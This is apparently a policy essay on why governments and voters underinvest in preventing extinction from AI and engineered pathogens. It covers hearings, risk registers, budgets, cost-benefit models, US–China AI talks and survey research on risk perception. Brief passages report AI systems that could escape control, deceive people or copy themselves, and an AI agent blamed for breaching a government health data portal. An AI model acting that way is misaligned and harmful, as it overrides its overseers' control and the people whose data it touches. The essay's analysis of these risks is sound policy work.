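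Witnesses had raised the subject in Congress earlier. Wasil and Durgin's collection includes 2023 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that a powerful enough AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. It also includes a 2024 document in which four senators asked committees to work out how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be. Because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks, their collection shows that such statements exist in both countries, but not how common they are. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. How often extinction comes up at a hearing therefore depends heavily on whom the committee invites.

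A roundtable on 16 April 2026 gives a more recent picture of members' own worries. A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee invited AI executives and academics to discuss "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", and Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced on a congressman's website, describes what eight members said:

- James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots
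- William Timmons asked whether to outlaw AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness
- John McGuire feared that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let US forces kill
- Yassamin Ansari objected to the use of AI in the war with Iran and to its energy use
- Dave Min expected a "revolution" if Congress did not prepare for the effects on ordinary people
- Maxwell Frost doubted that Congress would pass sensible safeguards before it was too late
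- Eric Burlison praised the industry and asked how districts could attract AI firms
- Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction"

Only Crane's question is clearly about something like extinction. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but wanted the government to fund serious safety research. The report quotes no member on engineered pathogens. This was one meeting, and a journalist chose the quotes, so the proportions mean little. Still, the members could raise any concern about AI, and most named problems that already existed.

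On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a debate in Britain's House of Lords by calling superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (*AI Systems*, 2026, in Hansard, Parliament's official record). He asked ministers to protect the country and humanity from risks including extinction, and feared they might have only five years to do it. When peers asked about superintelligence again on 26 January and 3 February, the government answered more calmly. It first stressed that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A week later it accepted that some experts expect AI to exceed human abilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Hansard, 2026). Both times it pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government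 body that assesses serious risks from advanced AI.

In Britain, a House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control over AI quotes the head of MI5, the domestic security service. He said it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, though he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios.

Much of this parliamentary activity depends on a few campaigners. Fairfax thanked the group ControlAI for helping with his speech. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked members of PauseAI, according to Westminster Brief. Fortune (2026) reports that Baroness Berger, who asked the February question, leads ControlAI's campaign among politicians. ControlAI also wrote a bill against superintelligence, though Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of its type rarely become law.

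The speakers may be entirely sincere, but a rise in mentions in Hansard would partly reflect how well two small groups organise. There seems to be no published count of extinction mentions in Hansard or the Congressional Record for 2025 or 2026. These debates show that the subject has become acceptable to raise in Parliament, but without a count it is unclear what share of parliamentary time it takes up.

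### National risk assessments

An official risk assessment commits a government to a list of dangers and usually to some planning for them, which a politician's passing mention of extinction does not. For a long time these lists left out the worst cases. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) found that New Zealand's 2019 disaster strategy didn't mention global catastrophic or existential risks, and neither did the UN disaster agreement it followed, the Sendai Framework. New Zealand also kept a register of 42 national risks, but it was secret, so nobody outside government could check it. The country's pandemic plans had concentrated on influenza and did not fit the coronavirus that arrived in 2020.

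When Boyd and Wilson examined the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, it mentioned AI once in passing, and it covered a nuclear attack but not the nuclear winter that might follow one. The 2023 edition had slightly more on AI. It classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that does gradual damage, and listed misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples.

Biological dangers are much better established in the register. The 2023 edition has entries for a pandemic and for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Its reasonable worst case for a pandemic is up to 840,000 deaths in the UK, a little over 1% of the population. An engineered virus that killed half the country would far exceed that scenario. The omission is partly deliberate, because the register exists to help emergency services and businesses prepare for plausible events, and they can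 do little with a scenario that leaves nobody to respond. As a result, a government that plans seriously for pandemics may still have no plan for the kind that worries researchers most.

The United States has gone furthest in officially listing extinction as a risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. It required the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to assess such risks over the next 30 years and draw up plans. The two agencies asked a research centre run by RAND, a policy research organisation, to do the analysis. The assessment, RAND (2024), covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

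The official assessment lists AI as a separate hazard, as it does nuclear war. Engineered pathogens are not listed separately among the six hazards and fall under severe pandemics. Congress passed the Act as part of a much larger bill, which shows how a risk can enter the law without entering public debate. The assessment's effect on government is harder to see, because a duty to assess a risk does not require anyone to reduce it.

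Some official papers mention the danger without committing anyone to act. Policy Horizons Canada (2023), from the Canadian government's foresight organisation, lists "uncontrolled or misaligned artificial intelligence" and lone bioterrorists among the global existential risks that have gained the most attention. Like the British report that included Beckstead and Ord's chapter, it carries a disclaimer that its contents don't necessarily represent the government's views.

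### Budgets

Ord's *The Precipice* makes the best-known spending comparison. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, while an average McDonald's restaurant cost $2.8 million a year to run. The comparison probably still holds. McDonald's spent about $8.2 billion in 2023 on roughly 2,100 restaurants of its own, or nearly $4 million each. The treaty's budget would have to nearly triple to match that. Its members agreed in December 2022 to add one post to its small support unit in Geneva, which would increase the budget by far less.

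The comparison is a fair comment on the treaty but a misleading measure of what the world spends against biological weapons. The support unit organises meetings and collects countries' reports on their own activities. It has no inspectors because the treaty did not provide for any. Nearly all the money for protection is in national budgets. Posner reported more than $2 billion for US terrorism defence in 2003, which is over a thousand times the treaty's budget in Ord's comparison. The gap shows that countries will pay far more for their own defence than for a shared one.

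Public AI safety institutes are bigger than the treaty's support unit but small by the standards of government. The UK's AI Security Institute, the best funded of them, has about £66 million a year. The Department for Transport gave English councils nearly £1.6 billion, about 24 times as much, to maintain local roads in 2025–26. In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the equivalent body in 2024.

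Only part of these sums goes towards preventing extinction, because the British institute also studies fraud, cyberattacks and other crimes. Work on how to test or control advanced AI may help with both ordinary and extreme risks, so spending on it cannot be divided neatly between them.

Governments spend far more on building AI than on making it safe. Stanford HAI lists a $2.4 billion infrastructure package in Canada and a $117 billion commitment in France. The Canadian package, which is in Canadian dollars, included $50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute, about 2% of the total. By Parson's reasoning, that share is too small only if more money would achieve something, and early safety research might need talented people more than money.

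Private money also pays for this work, so a low public budget doesn't mean that it goes unfunded. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, received more than $600 million to address existential risk from AI. That is roughly seven times the British institute's annual budget. However, a non-profit cannot inspect a company or make it change its plans.

### Where the measures agree

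For AI, nearly every measure shows attention rising quickly since 2023, but extinction is a small part of it. The Swedish politicians and most members of Congress did not raise the subject, and the members who did often raised it at hearings about something else or with campaigners' help. Thorstad argues that the "unprecedented level of international concern" is greater than the arguments for it justify, citing the 2023 UK summit and a California bill on extreme AI risks that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. He is right that concern has grown, but attention that starts near zero can grow many times over and still be slight.

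Biotechnology shows almost the reverse pattern. Governments have had a treaty, budgets and emergency plans for biological dangers for decades, so they have not neglected the field as a whole. But the plans cover disasters far smaller than extinction, Boyd and Wilson found almost nothing about extinction in UN documents, and nobody has searched politicians' speeches for engineered pathogens as thoroughly as for AI. Some of the recent attention to biological dangers has come from concern about AI. In 2024 the US senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published a framework for extreme AI risks that included the danger of advanced systems helping someone develop a biological weapon.

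## Why governments and politicians gain little from prevention

Prevention brings governments and politicians little in return, which may partly explain the small budgets and rare mentions. A country that lowers the risk of extinction pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else. Its leaders get little credit for a disaster that never happens. With AI, they may also fear that caution will help a rival.

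### Who pays and who benefits

A lower risk of extinction is a global public good, so every government has a reason to free-ride on protection that others pay for.

The strength of that reason depends mostly on the country's size. A government that counts only its own citizens, and expects no help from others, should pay for a measure if

s × Δp × N × v > c

Here s is the country's share of world population, Δp is the reduction in the probability of extinction, N is the number of people alive, v is the value the government places on saving one life, and c is the cost. Since s × N is the country's population, the left side is the expected number of its own citizens saved, multiplied by v.

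Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and lowers the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. With 8.2 billion people alive, it saves 82,000 lives on average. The table uses a value of $10 million per life, close to the figures US agencies use.

| | Expected lives saved | Value | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 82,000 | $820 billion | Yes |
| United States | 3,400 | $34 billion | Yes |
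| Germany | 840 | $8.4 billion | No |
| New Zealand | 52 | $0.5 billion | No |

The measure's benefit to the world is worth 82 times its cost, yet New Zealand would lose about $9.5 billion by paying for it alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, a country needs 100 million people to break even, and only about 16 countries are that large. At that value, the European Union would also gain if its members paid together, although none of them would gain by paying alone. Most of the 16 countries are much poorer than the United States and would probably use a lower value, but China has so many people that it would gain even at $1 million a life.

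Free-riding therefore explains neglect by small states better than neglect by large ones. It fits New Zealand, whose 2019 disaster strategy left out global catastrophic risks. It is a poor explanation for the United States and China, which lead the development of AI and have enough people at stake to justify paying for a worthwhile preventive measure alone.

Large countries still have some reason not to pay for prevention. The United States receives only about one twenty-fourth of the benefit, so a purely self-interested US government would reject any measure whose benefit to the world was less than 24 times its cost. If the measure above cost $50 billion, the United States would lose by paying for it alone, even though the world would gain 16 times that amount. The United States and China might also each wait for the other to pay.

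An agreement to share costs would solve much of this. If every country paid in proportion to its population, New Zealand would owe about $6.3 million for a benefit of $0.5 billion. But each country would gain slightly more by leaving the agreement while the others stayed in.

The same reasoning helps explain why countries pay far more for their own biological defences than for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose staff work for every member. Published AI safety research is more like the treaty, because any country can use it without paying for it.

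### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends

If the United States gains from paying alone, doing so should already pass its normal tests for public spending. Shulman and Thornley work this out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which considers global catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, a lower threshold than extinction. Using Ord's figures for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war), they estimate a combined risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade.

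They propose a ten-year programme for the US government, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to check wastewater for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the decade's risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average.

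At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that value, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

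The weak point is the assumption that the programme would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. This illustrates the assumption but is not evidence for it. By their figures, the programme would break even if it lowered the risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of their starting estimate. If the true risk is a tenth of that estimate, the programme would have to remove a third of the risk to break even.

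Their case is much stronger for biology than for AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, about $300 billion is for biological risks and at most $10 billion is for AI. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that damaging have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost per year. A US official could defend most of the programme on these grounds without mentioning extinction, so silence about extinction does not always mean that a government is neglecting the danger. AI has no comparable record of past disasters to support such a case.

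Shulman and Thornley base their case on the interests of living people, partly because voters would reject the policies that follow from the best-known moral argument. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that the loss would be overwhelming if future generations never existed. A government that took this literally would cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and it would soon lose office. Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They think governments should go further, and fund projects that mainly help later generations, only as far as present citizens are willing to pay. One such project would be building refuges from which people could rebuild civilisation.

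Writers on extinction risk often point out that future people cannot vote. That matters less if living Americans would receive most of the benefit of prevention. It is then harder to explain why politicians don't provide it, since their own voters would gain.

### What voters reward

A politician can fund a measure that benefits citizens and gain nothing from it. When prevention works, voters see no disaster and can't tell whether there would have been one. The benefit may also come after the politician has left office, and officials themselves complain about the pressure to focus on the short term.

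Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested the idea by comparing US federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They checked whether the president's party did better in a county when either kind of spending there rose in the three years before an election, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in the vote.

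Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, and on average $27,000 of relief spending gained one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even though each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

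Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had voted more strongly for the president's party received more relief, but not significantly more preparedness money.

The $7 estimate has a wide margin of error, from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end would repay the spending. It is also an average for the projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra accept that the next project funded would probably achieve less.

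They found that short terms of office did not explain the pattern well. Preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no more votes than the rest, and neither did especially large ones. The form of the relief mattered more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris, did not. Voters apparently rewarded money they received themselves but not public goods, and preparedness is nearly always a public good.

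Part of the reason may still be that voters care too little about the future. A flood barrier that the government finishes before an election may not protect anyone until years later, so the test of single-term projects cannot rule this out.

Preventing extinction looks even less rewarding for politicians than preventing floods. It gives nobody money directly and favours no particular county. Floods also recur, so voters can eventually punish a government that failed to prepare, but nobody would survive an extinction to do the same. However, Healy and Malhotra measured how voters responded to spending in their own county, and a president who campaigned on a national programme against pandemics might get more credit. They also found no clear penalty for preparedness spending, so a politician who cares about prevention can probably fund some of it without losing votes.

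Voters might reward prevention more if they were better informed about it. A later study in the journal *Political Behavior*, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), suggests that people oppose preparedness spending because they don't know its advantages over relief, not because they have never lived through a disaster. Those advantages are easier to explain for floods, where officials can point to the damage that earlier projects prevented, than for a disaster that has never happened.

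### Long-term protection that governments do fund

Governments have funded some prevention despite weak incentives. In 1998 the US space agency NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and it reached that goal around 2011. In 2022 its DART mission, which cost about $325 million, deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. By the rule above, the benefit to the United States alone would justify that cost if the mission lowered the probability of extinction by about one in ten million.

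Asteroid detection had several political advantages. It was cheap, scientists could count the objects they had found, and no industry stood to lose from it. The United States paid for it even though every other country benefited, much as the rule predicts for a large state. Most proposals to make AI safer lack at least one of these advantages, because their results are hard to count or companies would bear the cost.

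Governments sometimes act beyond narrow self-interest. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners in its social cost of carbon, the official estimate of the damage carbon dioxide emissions cause. An administration that treated extinction risk the same way would approve far more measures, because it would count all 82,000 lives in the example instead of 3,400.

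The US government is willing to spend money on pandemic protection, within limits. The Biden administration's 2023 budget asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for biological threats, but Congress never approved the full sum. For AI, Shulman and Thornley welcome $20 million in safety research grants from the US National Science Foundation. Their own proposal allows for up to $10 billion over ten years, 500 times as much.

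### The fear of falling behind

Competition between countries gives large states a reason for inaction beyond free-riding. If the United States slows its AI companies to make them safer, it bears the expense and may also let China take the lead and gain military and economic power. Some members of Congress already discuss advanced AI mainly as a race, and a colleague who warns about extinction can expect to be told that slowing down would help China, which makes it politically safer to say nothing.

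The usual answer is that an AI system beyond human control would be as dangerous to the winner as to the loser. The strength of that answer depends on how much racing raises the risk, so much of the argument about the race is about that probability. At $10 million a life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3.4 quadrillion. If racing raised the probability of extinction by one percentage point, the expected loss to the United States would be $34 trillion, roughly a year of its economic output, and few leads would be worth that much. If racing added only 0.001 points, the expected loss would be $34 billion, and many governments would accept it for a lasting advantage.

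If China continued at full speed, an American slowdown might remove only a small part of the danger while giving up the lead. Both countries could prefer mutual restraint to a race and still end up racing because neither trusts the other to hold back. Shulman and Thornley add that the country or company most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that most underestimates the danger. Caution by everyone else does little good if that one goes ahead.

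Competition is probably a weaker reason for silence about engineered pathogens. A country gives up little by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, although its firms may lose some customers to foreign suppliers that don't screen. The greater obstacle is that countries suspect each other of running secret weapons programmes, and a treaty without inspectors cannot settle those suspicions.

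China's experts and officials have also acknowledged that AI could escape control. Wasil and Durgin collected such statements, including a paper in which computer scientists at Peking University warn that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. A Chinese standards body has told providers of AI services to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. These statements weaken the claim that only Americans worry about losing control of AI, but they don't show that Beijing would accept slower AI development.

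A more direct test began in September 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to regular talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks aren't necessarily limited to systems far beyond human ability. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' wording. Each promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to the other. Neither passage mentions extinction or loss of control.

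US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks on AI in September, and the two governments set the next for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Bessent's aims included sharing good ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

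These steps are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, which holds that rivals cannot cooperate on AI safety at all. Recent accidents probably helped bring them about. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal, so an AI system built in one country can cause trouble in another. But the US and China can exchange views and promise to report accidents without giving up their positions in the race.

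Even the incident channel needs much more work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to share. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

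Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries were still arguing over American restrictions on advanced AI chips when the leaders met.

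An agreement that slowed both countries' companies would be a much harder test of the race argument. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that called for care. He then said the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

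## Why voters and officials find extinction hard to weigh

Politicians would gain more from prevention if voters demanded it. One explanation for why they don't is that people misjudge risks that have no precedent or could kill an enormous number of people. The fullest version of this argument is a book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), by a writer best known for warning about AI. It collects several decades of experiments on errors of judgement and applies them to human extinction.

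Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, made a related argument in a 2016 article and a public lecture, summarised in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. In a tragedy of the commons, people overuse something they share, such as a fishery, though experience can teach them to act together. Wiener's "uncommons" are catastrophes so rare that people have no experience of them to learn from.

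Most of the experiments that Yudkowsky collected concern ordinary dangers, small sums of money or puzzles. He acknowledged that nobody had yet run experiments on how people think about existential risk, so he was extrapolating to extinction from studies of subjects such as floods and lakes. Psychologists have since tested parts of that extrapolation.

### Dangers nobody has lived through

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1973 whether R is more often the first letter of an English word or the third. Most chose the first. R is more often the third letter, but words like "rope" are easier to think of than words like "park".

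The same habit distorts judgements about death. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also wrongly thought murder killed more people than diabetes. A follow-up study found that these errors closely matched which deaths two newspapers reported.

Research on floods bears more directly on why people neglect disasters. Many people refuse flood insurance even when subsidies push the price far below its fair value. In 1962 Robert Kates studied how people on flood plains make decisions and concluded that managers saw no need to worry about losses larger than those from recent floods. Dams can make this worse by stopping the small floods. People then take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood does so much damage that average yearly losses rise.

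Yudkowsky then says that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced one. Wiener calls this the "unavailability heuristic". The idea is plausible, but the flood studies do not test it, and the 1978 study complicates it. People in that study overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Few of them can have witnessed a murder, so news coverage seems to have mattered more than experience. If so, extinction caused by AI may be quite easy to bring to mind, since films have shown versions of it for decades. Yudkowsky has a different worry about those films. He thinks people treat them as if they were historical cases, and in films somebody usually saves the world.

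People may treat COVID-19 as the worst that an engineered pathogen could do, just as they treat past floods as the limit for future ones. British planners have considered somewhat worse pandemics, the worst of which would kill roughly four times as many people in the UK as COVID-19 did, according to their risk register.

The lack of past examples also causes trouble for people who reason carefully. Nathan and Hyams note that people often estimate a probability by counting how often something has happened before. For human extinction that count is always zero, however large the risk. If 1,000 planets each faced a 10% chance of extinction per century and another 1,000 faced a 0.1% chance, about 349 of the first group and 990 of the second would still have inhabitants after ten centuries. All of those inhabitants would look back on a history without an extinction. They could take their survival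 as some evidence that they live on a safer planet, though philosophers dispute how far that reasoning goes.

Wiener concludes that the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for acting early than uncertainty is. Governments are uncertain about most new products too, but with those they can start with a weak rule and tighten it after the first accidents. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely, so acting early still requires careful analysis.

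### Numbers too large to feel

In the best-known experiment on large numbers, researchers told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for nets. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so the amount was only 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds.

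Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value saving many lives little more than saving few. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that when people are asked what they would pay to save birds from oil, they picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and that the feeling this image produces determines the amount, while the number of birds has little effect.

The researchers who ran the study drew a different lesson. They were testing contingent valuation, a survey method that the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* describes as a way to estimate how much people value public goods simply because they exist. Officials can use such surveys to work out what a polluter owes after an oil spill, but *Experimental Contingent Values for Reducing Environmental Damage from Oil Spills*, which reports on the same research, concludes that the method is too unreliable for this.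 The full account, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 2010), first appeared in 1992 under the copyright of Exxon, which as an oil company had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

Exxon's interest does not make the figures wrong, but the researchers' interpretation affects what we can infer from them about attitudes to extinction. If people have no settled idea of what a temporary loss of wild birds is worth to them, they may name a sum they would give to any environmental cause. Such answers would reveal little about how they weigh human lives.

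Studies of human deaths provide better evidence. In one that Yudkowsky cites, researchers raised the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The amount people would pay to remove the risk rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Another experiment multiplied the number of lives saved by ten and found no effect.

Yudkowsky also cites evidence that people's concern grows roughly logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount. Starting from a single death, it takes eight tenfold increases to reach 100 million deaths and 9.9 to reach all 8.2 billion people. Extinction would then feel only about a quarter worse than a disaster that killed 100 million, although it would kill 82 times as many people. Nobody has measured concern across that range, so this is an extrapolation from much smaller numbers.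 Wiener calls the effect "mass numbing".

One experiment gives a reason to doubt that people's insensitivity to large death tolls applies fully to extinction. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate their support for airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Equipment that would save 150 lives scored 10.4 on average, but equipment that would save 98% of 150 lives scored 13.6. People apparently found a proportion easier to judge than a number. "Everyone" is also a proportion, so the idea of extinction may move people more than a death toll of 8.2 billion does.

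### Attractive technologies

Another error, more specific to new technology, is to judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by one overall feeling about it. People tend to do this when they know little about the technology. Melissa Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Evidence of larger benefits made people think the risks were smaller, and evidence of larger risks made them think the benefits were smaller, although neither followed logically from the other. The effect grew when people had to answer quickly.

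Yudkowsky reports that he once made the mistake of fearing technologies less when he expected more benefit from them. He feared an engineered virus most, nanotechnology less, and AI least. After years of work on the subject, he still expected much the same benefits but had reversed the order of his fears. His experience suggests that enthusiasm for useful AI products could keep people from seeing their dangers, though a single anecdote cannot show how common this is among voters.

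### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Even a person who gets the probability and the death toll right may not think extinction deserves special attention. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would prevent all future generations.

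In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said whether the first 80% of deaths or the last 20% made the greater difference. The researchers counted those who chose the last 20% as finding extinction uniquely bad.

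In the British sample, 257 people received this plain version. Of the 213 who gave the expected ranking, only 50, or 23%, found extinction uniquely bad. Other participants received one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. In the third, participants read a reminder that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. In the last, they read that humanity, if it survived, would eventually live for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

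| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras as victims | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

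The samples contained 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The zebra and sterility versions were meant to weaken sympathy for the victims, and the results suggest that this sympathy normally draws attention away from the future, though the increase for sterility among Americans was not statistically significant. The promise of a very good future had the largest effect. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be about as good as the present, so the promised future was much better than the one people would otherwise have expected.

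Some of the change may come from how the researchers worded the questions. The reminder about the future nearly states the argument for one of the two answers, and participants may have taken it as a hint. The percentages also exclude anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the students who received the plain version.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that these attitudes could partly explain why societies invest little in preventing extinction. They add that the answers may not be people's considered views, since participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

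But the majority's answer to the plain question need not be a miscalculation. With 8.2 billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe would kill about 6.6 billion, and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion. Anyone who cares mainly about people now alive should find the first loss greater. Many philosophers reject that moral position.

There is still a strong case for preventing extinction. In the survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and on average they rated the need to prevent it at 6.0 out of 7. Shulman and Thornley's spending programme also passes a cost-benefit test that counts only the interests of living Americans. The experiment therefore helps explain why governments may treat extinction as just another very large disaster, but not why they would do little about disasters that kill billions.

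### Belief without priority

An inability to imagine extinction does not seem to be the main problem, because people do not give it a very low probability. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports two online surveys of Americans, with 185 participants in 2022 and 251 in 2024, in which the median estimate for the next 100 years was 5%. Among 143 people in China it was 15%, though the difference between the countries was not statistically significant.

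These figures cover extinction from any cause. The American median is close to the 6% that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. This counts against the prediction in Wiener's lecture that experts would worry more than the public about such risks.

The public's estimates are not very stable, however. Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. Public estimates for AI also fell enormously when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Many people probably have no fixed probability in mind until a researcher asks for one. Still, nothing in the surveys suggests that the public consistently dismisses the danger.

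In the 2022 survey, 92% of Americans said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and 63% agreed that reducing it "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on this and believed it already spent 2%. That 2% would be about $2 trillion a year, so unless people were counting armies and climate policy, they greatly overestimated current spending. People who believe so much is already being spent on a problem have less reason to complain that it is neglected.

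The results changed when participants had to compare extinction with other issues. In the 2024 survey, they ranked eight problems by importance for society. Reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

The availability account also does not easily explain why participants ranked car crashes last, below extinction. Few deadly dangers are more familiar, so familiarity alone evidently does not make something a priority. Participants also disagreed strongly about extinction, which the average rank does not show. Their answers varied more than if everyone had picked a rank at random, which means that many people put extinction near the top and many others near the bottom.

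The same gap between belief and priority appears among AI researchers, very few of whom name existential risk as their main concern. A poll that covers only whether people think AI might end humanity is therefore a poor guide to how much they prioritize that risk.

People might rank extinction low because they think its probability is too low to make it a top priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, the median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. The researchers then tried to lower this threshold in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which made the larger stakes of extinction easier to see. Their median threshold was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. But this comparison did not significantly change their preferences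 for dividing limited resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare.

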